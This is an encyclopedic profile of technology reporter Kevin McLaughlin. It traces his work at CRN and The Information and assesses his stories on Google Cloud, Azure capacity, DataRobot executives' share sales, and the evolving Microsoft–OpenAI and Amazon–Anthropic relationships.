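# Kevin McLaughlin, reporter on cloud computing and AI at The Information

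## Who is Kevin McLaughlin, and what jobs has he held?

Kevin McLaughlin is a technology journalist who writes about cloud computing, artificial intelligence and enterprise technology (software, hardware and services for businesses and other large organisations). He worked for 11 years at CRN, a trade publication for firms that resell and install business technology, before joining The Information, a subscription news site in San Francisco, in 2016. He left The Information in the late summer of 2023 and returned in October 2024.

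Much of his reporting is about cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power and storage over the internet. The main ones are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Banks and retailers rent from them so that they don't have to build and run their own data centres. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop leading AI models, rent on a much larger scale because training and running those models takes a great deal of processing capacity, or "compute". Knight (2026), in *AI agents become the new developers AWS must win at re:Invent*, put Anthropic's spending on AWS at more than $110 billion. Spending that much makes a lab heavily dependent on its supplier, and Anthropic has looked for ways to reduce that dependence. According to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*, it held early talks in 2026 to lease up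 to 1 gigawatt of capacity (data centres are measured by the electricity they draw) directly from a developer majority-owned by the investment firm Apollo Global Management.

McLaughlin came to all this from the older end of the business, the selling of servers and software to companies.

### Early jobs and CRN

McLaughlin started at The Bangkok Post, an English-language daily in Thailand. He was later a reporter at Business 2.0, a magazine about the first dot-com era, and a technical writer for the research and development division of France Telecom, the French telephone company. This order comes from his profile page at The Information, which has no dates before 2016. The profile lists his most recent jobs first and puts France Telecom before Business 2.0, so the France Telecom job was probably the later of the two. He attended Colgate University. Roush (2023), in *The Information reporter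 McLaughlin departs*, gives the same steps in almost the same words, most likely taken from the profile, so it adds little independent confirmation. Counting back 11 years from 2016 puts his start at CRN in about 2005.

CRN dates from 1982 and belongs to The Channel Company. "The channel" is the industry's term for the resellers, consultants and service firms through which technology makers sell to businesses. A hospital that needs new servers, for example, will often buy them from a reseller that also installs and maintains them, and may never deal with the manufacturer. CRN's readers include systems integrators, value-added resellers, IT consultants and managed service providers, which run a customer's computer systems for a fee. It covers products, the terms manufacturers offer these firms, and the executives who set those terms.

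Advertising pays for at least part of this. The Channel Company's *Reach 400,000+ Solution Providers with a CRN Print Advertising Campaign* offers technology marketers space in a magazine with six issues a year. By the publisher's own figures, the magazine has a circulation of 100,000 and reaches 400,000 readers, counting colleagues who are passed a copy. As is ordinary for a trade publication, the companies CRN writes about also have a reason to advertise in it.

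Reporters on this beat have an advantage because resellers hear things early. Manufacturers brief their bigger partners on changes before announcing them, and the partners, whose income depends on those changes, talk. One example is CRN's October 2014 story *Sources: Cisco May Stop Investing In VCE Joint Venture*, whose author is uncertain. VCE, a joint venture of Cisco, the storage company EMC and the software company VMware, sold ready-assembled data centre equipment. CRN reported, citing people privy to the discussions, that VCE executives had told top partners at a meeting not to be surprised by a change of ownership. One reseller added, anonymously, that EMC was now in charge when deals closed. Cisco replied that it was not pulling out. Most of the story would be of limited interest to the general public, but it mattered a good deal to firms that had built their business on selling VCE's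 machines.

### Two CRN stories from 2016

Writers elsewhere credited two CRN stories from the spring of 2016 to McLaughlin by name, and the two fared very differently.

The earlier one, CRN's *Cloud Makes For Strange Bedfellows*, appeared on 16 March. Gruber (2016), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, named McLaughlin and Joseph Tsidulko as its reporters. Citing anonymous sources, the article reported that Apple had become a Google cloud customer late in 2015 and had sharply cut, but not ended, its use of AWS, which ran parts of iCloud. The sources also said Google executives had told partners that Apple was spending between $400 million and $600 million. CRN said it could not confirm the figure and did not know whether it meant a yearly rate or a fixed amount of capacity.

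The ambiguity matters because Google's cloud business was small then. Synergy Research, a market research firm, estimated that Google's main cloud products brought in under $300 million in the last quarter of 2015, and put Google's market share at 4 percent, compared with 31 percent for AWS. If the Apple figure was a yearly rate, it equaled at least a third of those products' revenue at the time.

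AWS's spokeswoman responded by complaining of vendors who imply "competitive defection" where there is none, a complaint that did not deny that Apple had bought anything from Google. Investors still took the report seriously, and *Google steps onto Amazon's turf with Apple cloud deal* (Gonzalez, 2016) recorded a 2.6 percent fall in Amazon's shares after it. The report also got some support from a competitor, The Information. Its reporter Amir Efrati, cited in SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud to power Apple’s iCloud* (2016), said the move would take a year and would probably not earn Google much, because AWS had lost money on iCloud. Efrati was later the editor who announced McLaughlin's return to The Information.

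The second story went wrong. On 10 May, CRN's *Sources: CEO Gelsinger To Step Down After Dell-EMC Deal Closes* reported that VMware's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, planned to leave once Dell completed its $67 billion purchase of EMC, VMware's parent company. One source named the former Microsoft executive Tony Bates as a possible successor. Some of the sources expected an announcement at VMware's annual conference at the end of August.

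VMware and EMC denied the report at once, and CRN put VMware's denial in the headline. Virtualization Review's *VMware CEO Gelsinger Emphatically Denies Report of His Departure* (2016), which identifies McLaughlin as the report's author, quotes Gelsinger telling an investor conference in Miami that there was "absolutely no merit or substance" to the rumour. The denials alone are weak evidence, because companies do deny true stories about departing executives. But Gelsinger then stayed for nearly five years, which is stronger evidence that the report was wrong. He left in February 2021 to run the chipmaker Intel, as Computer Weekly's *VMware CEO Pat Gelsinger to step down* reported.

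A plan may have existed and changed. Several of VMware's senior executives had left in the previous nine months, and Gelsinger had just missed his usual appearance at EMC's conference, both signs of strain. But the sharpest quotations in the story come from a single high-level source at EMC, who blamed Gelsinger for the poor sales of a VMware cloud service and complained that he was not easy to work with. The source seems to have been taking sides in a dispute, but readers could not weigh the source's position because the source was anonymous.

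### The Information

McLaughlin moved to The Information later in 2016, after the Gelsinger story. Jessica Lessin, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, founded it in 2013. Nieman Lab (2021), which covers the news business, reported that she still owned all of it and that it was profitable.

The site was small when he arrived. Fortune (2016) counted 18 staff that August, twice as many as the year before. It carried no advertising and relied on subscriptions at $399 a year. The fullest account from that time, the Columbia Journalism Review's *Inside (The) Information* (2016), put the full-time reporting staff at ten and the output at two stories a day. Lessin had planned the coverage after questioning six people in technology and finance whom she considered typical of her readers. She chose exclusives and long analytical pieces, and left routine announcements to other outlets. The Information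 also uses "Exclusive" as a label for stories it says it reported first. It promises deeply reported articles on the technology business "you won't find elsewhere".

Its readers wanted something different from what CRN's wanted. A reseller reading about Apple and Google in 2016 might have wondered whether Google's cloud was now worth selling, while an investor would have wondered what the loss would do to Amazon. The Information sold to such investors and to executives at technology companies. Ten of the eleven most highly valued technology companies subscribed, CJR found. For $10,000 a year, professional investors could buy private conference calls and briefings with the reporting team. Subscribers also got an online forum where reporters posted, and McLaughlin once used it to ask whether Microsoft was "getting a pass" for outages and security problems at Azure.

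Without advertising, The Information avoided pressure from advertisers but faced a different pressure, because its subscribers were often the people it wrote about. CJR reported that some in the industry complained Lessin was too close to them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was a friend and a subscriber. Lessin answered that soft stories would be bad for business because her subscribers knew the industry well enough to recognise them. The site's investigation of Tony Fadell, the founder of the smart-home company Nest, gives her claim some support. It quoted an executive who likened him to a tyrant, and Fadell later announced that he was stepping down.

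McLaughlin's working methods had little need to change in one respect, since both publications rely heavily on anonymous sources. *How Six AWS Engineers Rebuilt Bedrock to Challenge Microsoft*, a typical example from The Information, describes trouble in early 2025 with Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Customers kept getting error messages and sometimes waited weeks for compute, "according to people with knowledge of" events inside the company. A reader can gather from that phrase that the sources were in a position to know, but not how many there were, whom they worked for or what they hoped to gain. Readers have to judge the account by the publication's past accuracy, any response from the company and, eventually, what happens.

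Internal documents, such as memos, presentations and sales figures, are the other usual source for this kind of reporting. They record dates and wording more reliably than memory does, but they reflect their writers' purposes, and a written plan doesn't prove that anyone carried it out. The best evidence for McLaughlin's second stint at The Information is also an internal document.

### Leaving and coming back

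Roush reported on 2 September 2023 that McLaughlin, "a reporter at The Information", was leaving the site. Roush did not give a reason or name McLaughlin's next employer.

Nearly fourteen months later Efrati, by then co-executive editor, sent the staff a memo introducing three reporters, which Roush (2024) published on 23 October 2024 in *The Information hires three new reporters*. Efrati wrote that McLaughlin had first worked there from 2016 to 2023 and would return on Monday 28 October, in San Francisco. He joked that McLaughlin had been on a "leave of absence", like Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president, who was then taking one. But he also wrote that McLaughlin "left", and Roush had reported a departure, so it is more likely that McLaughlin stopped working for the company than that he took leave. The break was friendly, and McLaughlin kept texting tips to several of his former colleagues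 throughout. There is no public record of what he did for a living in those months.

His profile page includes none of this and lists only 2016 as his start year. Anyone relying on it would overstate his continuous service by more than a year.

In the memo, which Talking Biz News published in full, Efrati called McLaughlin a "senior reporter" who would help cover the biggest stories in enterprise technology, AI and the cloud, and "serve as a resource for our newsroom". His profile page lists him only as "Reporter". The page may be out of date, or the site may not distinguish between ranks of reporter. Neither source describes him as an editor, nor does Roush's 2023 notice. Being a resource for the newsroom sounds like helping colleagues with contacts and background rather than supervising them.

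When Efrati welcomed McLaughlin back to The Information, he praised his earlier reporting on the software company DataRobot and his part in the early coverage of OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. He also said McLaughlin had shaped the publication's "collaborative culture."

The Information's *Kevin McLaughlin* page still listed him as a reporter around the summer of 2026. It is uncertain whether he was on staff at the end of that year.

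## What did he report about cloud companies and software startups?

### Google Cloud under Diane Greene

Early in his time at The Information, McLaughlin reported repeatedly on whether Google's cloud business could catch up with Amazon's and Microsoft's. Google had put Diane Greene in charge of the business in late 2015. She had co-founded VMware, whose software lets companies run several virtual servers on one machine, so she knew the large corporate customers that Google had struggled to win.

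In about August 2016, McLaughlin wrote *Google's Greene Recruits Outsiders for Cloud Army* for The Information. He reported that Greene's first nine months had passed without much fanfare, but that she had been hiring people from VMware and AWS, many of whom he listed. He thought they could help Google sign up corporate customers and partners, and might also help it earn back what it had paid for Bebop Technologies, Greene's startup.

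That autumn, in *How Diane Greene is Reinventing Google Cloud*, he described how Greene spent six months negotiating with Evernote, a maker of note-taking software, to win its data storage business. A technical problem nearly ended the talks, and she promised that Google would fix it quickly. Evernote's chief technology officer, Anirban Kundu, said on the record that her involvement was a big reason for choosing Google. One customer is weak evidence that Greene was reinventing Google Cloud, and a chief executive can't spend six months negotiating with every customer.

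*Why Google Will Replace Its Cloud Chief Diane Greene* appeared on 22 December 2017 as one of The Information's yearly winter forecasts. McLaughlin wrote that Greene hadn't "managed to move the needle" in two years and predicted that she would give up power in 2018. He almost certainly expected her successor to be Diane Bryant, a former Intel executive whose photograph ran beside Greene's. Google had welcomed Bryant to the cloud unit three weeks earlier.

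He was still unconvinced the following July, when Greene told Google's annual customer conference that the unit was now officially an enterprise company. In *Why Google Cloud Is Still a Work in Progress*, also for The Information, McLaughlin pointed out that Amazon and Microsoft each took in more from the cloud in a quarter than Google did in a year. He also recalled that Urs Hölzle, Google's infrastructure chief, had predicted the cloud would one day bring in more than advertising, but more than four years later it was not close to doing so.

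Greene announced on 16 November 2018 that she would leave in January. Thomas Kurian, formerly of Oracle, would replace her. So McLaughlin was right that Google would name a new cloud chief within the year, but the job did not go to Bryant. She had left in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud boss Diane Greene resigns* (2018).

Efrati wrote in the 2024 memo that McLaughlin had predicted Google's cloud chief, Diane Greene, would "get the boot". Whether she was forced out is harder to establish. Greene said she had planned to stay two years and stayed three, according to Vanian (2018) in *Google Cloud CEO Diane Greene Is Stepping Down*. She also kept her seat on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. However, ITPro's *A retrospective on Diane Greene's tenure as Google Cloud CEO* mentions several reports of internal conflict as a key reason for her exit. Both accounts could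 be true. The unit had passed $1 billion in quarterly revenue by early 2018, so it wasn't collapsing, but analysts still ranked it behind both rivals.

### Slack and the forecasts that missed

Efrati's other example of McLaughlin's foresight, which holds up better, is *Why Slack Will Be Acquired*, published in The Information on 2 January 2020. Slack, the workplace chat company, had gone public the previous June, and its shares had since fallen about 40 percent, which McLaughlin blamed on slowing revenue growth and stiffer competition.

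Eleven months later Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, agreed to buy Slack for $27.7 billion. The business podcast Acquired devoted an episode to the deal on 1 December, *Slack + Salesforce Emergency Pod with Packy McCormick of Not Boring* (2020). The Information calculated that Salesforce was paying over 50 percent more than Slack's market price before the news leaked. Slack's shares had recovered somewhat by then, so an investor who bought on the day of McLaughlin's forecast would have nearly doubled their money.

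McLaughlin's reasoning is open to some dispute. In *Slack CEO Downplays Microsoft as Factor in Salesforce Deal*, he called competition from Microsoft a big reason for the fall in Slack's shares. Stewart Butterfield, whom he was interviewing, played down its part in the sale to Salesforce. But executives who have just sold a company rarely say that a competitor drove them to sell.

But reporters at The Information made nearly three dozen forecasts for 2020 and more than 40 for 2021, and an editor looking back will remember the ones that came true. Some of McLaughlin's were wrong. In December 2016 he suggested that Alphabet might sell or spin off its internet access business, Google Fiber, the next year, and it did neither. In December 2019 he predicted that Marc Benioff would step down as co-chief executive of Salesforce during 2020. Benioff still held the post in 2022, when McLaughlin was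 reporting on Salesforce's earnings calls for The Information.

Ten days after the Slack deal, McLaughlin and Nick Wingfield wrote in The Information that Dropbox, Box and MongoDB were possible next acquisition targets. All three were still independent at the end of 2021.

Two of the five predictions were right, though the Google one only partly. That isn't a bad record for events this specific, since in any given year most companies aren't sold and most chief executives stay. Still, Efrati's description of it as a "knack" seems generous.

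### Microsoft and its cloud

In late February 2019, McLaughlin reported that Microsoft and VMware, old rivals, were working on a way for businesses to move programs that ran on VMware's software to Azure. Many companies had built their data centres around VMware, and rebuilding those programs for a new system was slow and expensive.

Bekker (2019), who writes about Microsoft for its resellers, summarised the report and said it drew on one person with direct knowledge of the project and six others who had been briefed on it. McLaughlin wrote that an announcement could be weeks away. It came about two months later, on 29 April, at a Dell conference in Las Vegas. Both companies promised full support for VMware's software on Azure. VMware's Pat Gelsinger, whose departure McLaughlin had wrongly reported at CRN three years before, was one of the chief executives who made the announcement.

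His report on Azure's shortage of computing capacity is harder to check, because only Microsoft knew how many spare servers it had. *Microsoft Cloud Computing System Suffering From Global Shortage* came out at the start of July 2022, and readers were arguing about it on 1 July under a Slashdot post with the same title (2022).

McLaughlin wrote in The Information that Azure had struggled to handle the extra use when companies sent their staff home in March 2020. Some customers had to wait to launch or update applications. Microsoft treated this as a temporary problem, but more than two years later, over two dozen Azure data centres around the world still had limited server capacity. Microsoft was operating in the "yellow zone", meaning it had fewer servers available than normal. The limits would probably last until early 2023 at more than half a dozen sites, including an important one in central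 Washington state.

His sources were an engineer at a major customer and two Microsoft managers who were dealing with the shortage. The forecast for 2023 came from only one of the managers.

McLaughlin gave the causes most plainly in a forum post for The Information's subscribers, where he cited high demand for cloud services and the global chip shortage. In *Reports indicate Microsoft Azure experiencing capacity availability constraints; lessons, implications*, Shih (2022), an outside analyst, praised the reporting and thought that weaknesses in how Microsoft planned capacity and procured data centres had also played a part. The distinction mattered to customers because a chip shortage would ease for every cloud provider at about the same time, while poor planning would be a reason to choose a different provider.

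Within days, other outlets gave some support to McLaughlin's story. ZDNet's *Azure's capacity limitations are continuing. What can customers do?* (2022) reported that customers were still running into capacity problems and that Microsoft officials were saying less about them in public than they had in 2020. Microsoft then told ZDNet that it was seeing unprecedented demand, according to Petri's *Microsoft Azure Reportedly Experiencing Capacity Shortages Amid Global Supply Chain Issues*. Petri also cites a report in The Telegraph that two British Azure regions had stopped offering some services to new customers. The Telegraph, not McLaughlin, gave Microsoft's support for Ukraine as one of the reasons.

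The shortage was real, and Microsoft more or less admitted it. The count of two dozen data centres still comes only from McLaughlin's three sources.

### DataRobot

McLaughlin's most consequential stories of these years were about DataRobot, a much smaller company founded in Boston in 2012. It sells software that automates much of the work of building predictive models, such as a bank's model of which borrowers will default. Co-founder Jeremy Achin ran the company until March 2021. It then named Dan Wright, its president and chief operating officer since January 2020, as his successor (DataRobot, 2021).

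In early 2022 McLaughlin reported in The Information on why DataRobot's board had pushed Achin out. Achin had feuded with his sales teams and resisted taking the company public. Chris Lynch, the board's chair, said on the record that the board also hoped a change would make DataRobot more welcoming to women. Four current and former insiders told McLaughlin that the board had heard accounts of misogyny under Achin.

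In the summer of 2021, after the change in leadership, several female managers complained about several male executives, at least two of whom had reported to Achin. The women alleged that these men favoured other men for promotion, made sexist remarks in meetings and threatened to fire women who complained to colleagues. DataRobot fired executives after the complaints, according to the story's headline.

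In June 2022, McLaughlin published a damaging article in The Information. Using confidential documents, he reported that five top executives, including Wright, had sold $32 million of their shares to investors in 2021, after a funding round valued DataRobot at $6.3 billion. The other 1,200 or so employees, some of whom had been there for nearly a decade, did not get the same chance.

None of the sellers was a founder. McLaughlin wrote that they had all been at the company for a year and a half or less when they sold. That looks slightly too short for Wright, who started in January 2020 and, according to a later summary in The Information, sold in the autumn of 2021. But he was a recent arrival compared with the staff who couldn't sell.

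McLaughlin contrasted the sales with the company's results. Costs had soared, growth had slowed, and DataRobot had missed one of Wright's revenue targets for 2021 by 75 percent. He estimated that DataRobot would be worth less than $1 billion at the multiples investors were paying for comparable public companies such as Palantir. DataRobot later answered its critics by saying that revenue had grown 38 percent in its last fiscal year. The two figures don't conflict, because a company can grow that fast and still miss an ambitious target badly.

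Wright apologised at a staff meeting, but only for the "optics" of the sales. He hadn't realised how people would see them, according to The Information's summary of McLaughlin's next story. In mid-July Ben Taylor, the company's chief AI evangelist, resigned in protest with a 1,160-word letter to colleagues. He called the sales immoral and argued that the executives must have known the company wasn't growing. Wright resigned on 20 July. DataRobot (2022) announced that he had "elected to step down" and would stay on as an adviser.

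In August McLaughlin reported in The Information that four more senior executives were leaving DataRobot. Two of them, chief financial officer Damon Fletcher and head of sales and marketing strategy Tom Levey, had sold shares alongside Wright. Later that month DataRobot cut 26 percent of its staff, which The Information was again first to report, according to TechTarget's *Troubled AI vendor DataRobot hit by more layoffs*.

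Efrati wrote in a memo, published in Talking Biz News, that McLaughlin's reporting "forced DataRobot's CEO and executive staff to resign". There is a good case that it forced Wright out, because the executives had sold shares quietly and the story gave employees a specific grievance. In *Turmoil at DataRobot*, written before Wright resigned, Dinsmore (2022) repeats a rumour that most of the engineers had told the board they would leave unless Wright did. If that is right, the story led to Wright's resignation by turning staff the board needed against him. Dinsmore was hardly neutral, however, as he was a former employee with 18,957 shares who wanted Wright gone.

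Contrary Research, an investor's research service, also says Wright was "forced to resign", but it cites no inside knowledge of the board's decision.

Wright had other problems too. TechTarget's *DataRobot CEO resigns amid turmoil* (2022) credits both The Boston Globe and The Information with detailing the trouble at the company. DataRobot had laid off about 70 people in May, and the stock market listing its executives expected had not happened. Dinsmore says the company had to cancel it after repeatedly missing sales targets. One analyst told TechTarget that competitors were catching up and that DataRobot had not yet absorbed the companies it had bought. McLaughlin's own report of the resignation, for The Information, mentioned "tepid revenue growth" before mentioning the uproar over the shares.

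A board might well have replaced Wright for the results alone, but probably not that month. The share story seems to have determined the timing and made him very hard to keep.

"Forced" fits the August departures less well. Fletcher and Levey had sold shares, and McLaughlin's sources described the shake-up as part of the fallout. But McLaughlin did not name the other two, chief product officer Nenshad Bardoliwalla and chief people officer Elise Leung Cole, among the sellers. The company was about to lose a quarter of its staff under a new interim chief executive, and senior people often leave at such times even without press coverage.

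## How did he come to report on OpenAI and Microsoft?

McLaughlin came to report on OpenAI through his coverage of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. In 2019, Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which agreed to build its products on Azure. McLaughlin had been writing for years about Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier and investor, by the time most people had heard of OpenAI.

### "Free Rent"

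In November 2022, about three months after the DataRobot layoffs, McLaughlin published *Free Rent: OpenAI Deal Shows One Way Microsoft Seeds Its Cloud* in The Information with Aaron Holmes, who became his regular co-author. The month comes from a repost titled *Why OpenAI Spent Barely a Dime on Microsoft's Cloud* (2022). ChatGPT came out on 30 November, so the story very probably came first, by a few weeks at most. It describes OpenAI as a company that sold access to AI for writing code and text and making images, which fits a date before ChatGPT's release.

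OpenAI's promise to use only Azure had looked like a big win for Microsoft over AWS and Google Cloud. But the deal included a lot of credits that could be spent only on Azure, and OpenAI used them to train its models on Microsoft's servers practically for free. According to internal data that The Information had seen, OpenAI therefore brought Azure hardly any revenue, even though its own sales had reached tens of millions of dollars.

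Credits are a cheap way to invest because server time that sells for a million dollars costs the owner of the servers less than that to provide. The saving shrinks when servers are scarce, because the owner could have rented them to paying customers.

In return, Microsoft got new software to sell and a customer that had promised not to use its competitors. McLaughlin and Holmes wrote that the deal might pay off as Microsoft sold more OpenAI-powered software to Azure customers. By January 2023, Microsoft expected much more. Its president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo that month projecting a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion. The memo became public at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which GeekWire covered.

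Two later accounts support the story. Fortune (2023) wrote that January that an undisclosed part of Microsoft's money had come as Azure credits. Quartz (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the Musk trial that OpenAI had received discounted computing early on, and that Microsoft had expected promotional benefits in exchange. A discount isn't the same as free server time, but OpenAI could easily have received both, since credits last longer at lower prices.

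### Word, email and a shortage of servers

In January 2023, Holmes and McLaughlin reported in The Information that Microsoft had discussed putting OpenAI's technology into Word, PowerPoint, Outlook and other programs, so that customers could generate text by typing a simple request. *Ghost Writer: Microsoft Looks to Add OpenAI's Chatbot Technology to Word, Email* attributed this to one person with direct knowledge of the effort.

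A second person said Microsoft had been applying OpenAI's models to customers' private data for more than a year, to make writing tools that suited each customer. The difficulty was training a model on one company's emails without leaking their contents to another company or to criminals. According to the story, the tools might also put customers off if they introduced mistakes.

Microsoft announced the product on 16 March. Semafor's *Microsoft brings AI chat to Word, Excel, and other Office products* called it Office 365 Copilot and described a demonstration of it making a PowerPoint presentation from a single typed sentence. Microsoft also showed Business Chat, a chatbot that uses information from a customer's Word, Outlook and Excel files to answer questions such as what to prepare for a meeting. Customers would have to wait some months for both.

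The story was right about its main point, that Microsoft would put OpenAI's models into its office programs and have them work on customers' own data. The method may have changed. Semafor described a Copilot that could draw only on information in the customer's own Office account, and a chatbot can look things up in a company's files without being trained on them. That would avoid much of the risk of leaks that the second source described.

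The warning about mistakes also held up. In mid-2025 Microsoft was still getting complaints about bugs in Copilot and its poor handling of tasks in Excel and PowerPoint, according to an account from The Information summarised in *Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'* (Parekh, 2026).

Earlier in the week of the Copilot announcement, The Information published *Microsoft Rations Access to AI Hardware for Internal Teams*, by Holmes and McLaughlin. Three current Microsoft employees told them that the company was short of the servers needed to run GPT-4, OpenAI's new model. Microsoft was limiting what some internal teams could use so that it would have enough for the chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and for the coming Office tools.

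McLaughlin had reported a more general shortage of Azure servers the summer before. This one was specific to AI, and it may have affected paying customers too. At least one told The Information about a long wait to use OpenAI's software through Azure.

### Selling the same models to the same customers

A few days after the Copilot announcement, Holmes and McLaughlin published *OpenAI and Microsoft Are Partners, Until They Vie for the Same Customers* in The Information. They wrote that Microsoft's investment gave it the right to sell OpenAI's software through Azure, while OpenAI licensed the same software directly. Both charged the same price, a fraction of a cent per query. A company that wanted to build GPT-4 into its product could therefore hear from two sets of salespeople offering nearly the same thing.

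Their financial arrangement made this odder. Microsoft was entitled to a share of OpenAI's profits, so it stood to gain even from a sale it lost to OpenAI. OpenAI was still running everything on Azure for free, so Microsoft was paying for the servers behind a competitor's product.

eMarketer's *Trouble is brewing in Microsoft-OpenAI collaboration, increasing acquisition likelihood* summarised more of the reporting. Microsoft had told Azure's sales staff to describe OpenAI's own licences as great for experimentation, but with "limited enterprise-grade capabilities" and fewer security and privacy features. That argument helped win over Touchcast, a software startup. OpenAI had an advantage of its own, because it controlled when Microsoft got new software. It was slow to hand over Whisper, which it had begun selling itself on 1 March, and a similar delay in letting Azure customers connect their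 software to ChatGPT helped it sign up Snap and Instacart first.

eMarketer concluded that Microsoft would try to buy OpenAI. This was its own forecast, not McLaughlin's, and the companies moved in the opposite direction.

Earlier in March, McLaughlin and another colleague, Jon Victor, had interviewed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Some critics had accused ChatGPT of a left-leaning bias, and Musk had confirmed the week before that he planned an "anti-woke" alternative. The interview, which dealt with Musk's criticism rather than cloud computing, ran in The Information as *OpenAI President on Musk Criticism: 'We Made a Mistake'*.

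The headline could make readers think Brockman conceded more than he did. The mistake he admitted was that OpenAI had been too slow to let users customise how the chatbot behaved. He said OpenAI did not want its AI to lean in any particular direction, which leaves open whether ChatGPT was in fact biased. He also said there were some lines AIs should never cross, so he was offering users more control but not complete control. Unlike most of what McLaughlin wrote about OpenAI in these months, the interview was on the record, so readers could judge Brockman's words for themselves.

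McLaughlin continued to cover other companies while reporting on OpenAI. The Information's list of his work from around the time of the interview also includes stories on Oracle's earnings, a funding round for a startup that helps companies control their cloud bills, and Salesforce's decision to add ChatGPT to its business software. The Salesforce story suggests that he kept coming across OpenAI partly because the software companies he already covered were becoming its customers.

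### Databricks and Nvidia

On 17 August 2023, not long before he left The Information, he and Holmes reported that Microsoft had found what they called a "second horse" in AI: Databricks, which makes software for analysing company data. Three people with direct knowledge of the plans told them that Microsoft would sell a new version of that software through Azure. Customers could use it to build their own AI models or adapt open-source ones instead of licensing OpenAI's.

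The headline in The Information was *Microsoft Plans AI Service With Databricks That Could Hurt OpenAI*. Microsoft would want such a product because a customer who built a model with Databricks would still be doing business with Azure, so Microsoft could make money without OpenAI. Lifeboat's *Microsoft plans AI service with Databricks that could hurt OpenAI* (2023), a copy of a Reuters item, notes that neither company immediately responded to questions about the report.

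The harm to OpenAI was always the more doubtful part of the story. Barry (2023), in *Where Does a Databricks-Microsoft AI Alliance Leave OpenAI?*, thought the plan made a lot of sense but was unlikely to have much effect. He seems to have been right. The story is more interesting because it showed that Microsoft was looking for an alternative to OpenAI in the same year that it invested $10 billion in the company.

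Just before he left that summer, McLaughlin also told colleagues in a group called the "AI Huddle" that relations between the chipmaker Nvidia and its biggest customers were about to get much more complicated, according to Efrati's memo in Talking Biz News. Efrati added that they did. The memo is an employer's recollection, written more than a year later to welcome McLaughlin back, and it doesn't say what complications he expected.

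Even if Efrati remembered the prediction exactly, it wasn't a surprising one. The Information had reported in April 2023, in a story that Slashdot excerpted, that Microsoft was preparing its own AI chip. Amazon, Google and Facebook already made their own. In the same story, The Information attributed the shortage of AI servers to Nvidia being almost the only company making the chips they needed. Nvidia's largest customers couldn't buy enough of its chips and were designing substitutes, so some friction was likely.

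### The partnership in late 2026

OpenAI no longer used Azure for free. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded that much revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. In the next three months it took in another $10 billion, which was about 11 percent of its revenue and more than it made from Xbox, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. The annual figure includes the share of its own revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft, so not all of it is payment for servers. But "Free Rent" had presented the credits as a way to seed the cloud business, and that now looks right.

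OpenAI was also free to buy cloud services from other companies. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud business, as Directions on Microsoft (2026) explained. At the same time, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft received a 27 percent stake in OpenAI, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*.

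OpenAI and Microsoft announced on 27 April 2026 that they had loosened their arrangement again (OpenAI, 2026). According to Microsoft, it remained OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new OpenAI products would normally appear first on Azure, but OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. OpenAI would continue to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

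McLaughlin's story about competing for customers came closest of his stories from this period to predicting all this. Two weeks before the April agreement, Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) reported on an internal memo in which OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, described demand through its new partnership with AWS as "frankly staggering". OpenAI now thought Microsoft had been holding it back.

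In July, Microsoft executives coached sales staff on how to compare the company's products with those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Microsoft trains sales staff to steer customers away from OpenAI, Anthropic* (Sunil, 2026). One executive said that Anthropic's Claude lacked proper security integrations when it worked inside Office programs. Azure's salespeople had said much the same about OpenAI in 2023, when they were selling OpenAI's models, but now Microsoft was also promoting its own.

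The rationing story pointed to another cause of the change, although it did not predict the change itself. Holmes and Efrati later wrote in The Information that OpenAI had outgrown the computing capacity Microsoft could provide. OpenAI planned to spend more on servers from Microsoft's rivals, mainly Oracle, than from Microsoft itself by the end of the decade.

The Databricks story was broadly right about Microsoft, but the alternative it named was not one of those that later mattered most in Microsoft's office software. Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that by July 2026 Microsoft was using its own models in place of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features of its apps. By October, Copilot was dividing its work among models from all three companies.

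## What has he reported since returning in 2024, and with whom?

Since October 2024, McLaughlin has often written about AI labs, mostly about their dealings with the cloud and software companies he already covered. The articles that can be dated run from July 2025 to May 2026, and Amazon comes up most often.

### Amazon, Anthropic and chips

Around the start of December 2025, as AWS's annual conference opened in Las Vegas, The Information published his exclusive *As AWS Preps New AI Models, Relations With Anthropic Get Complicated*. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider, but was also preparing its own models.

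Six months later, a colleague, Catherine Perloff, gave the fullest account of these complications in *Amazon Could Pay More for Anthropic Technology Under New Deal*. She reported that Anthropic had renegotiated what Amazon paid for the models inside Amazon's products. Amazon had paid by the hour of computing, but from 2027 it would pay by the token, a small piece of the text or other data that a model processes. According to the extracts in Parekh, Anthropic had been frustrated that Bedrock's engineers were slow to add its new features. AWS executives worried that too many Amazon products ran on Anthropic's models instead of Amazon's own model, Nova.

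Amazon denied that the new terms would raise its costs. But it seems not to have wanted to depend on one lab, since in early 2026 it agreed to put up to $25 billion more into Anthropic and up to $50 billion into OpenAI. By June, Perloff's profile at The Information described her as the reporter covering Amazon, so she seems to have taken over the story from McLaughlin.

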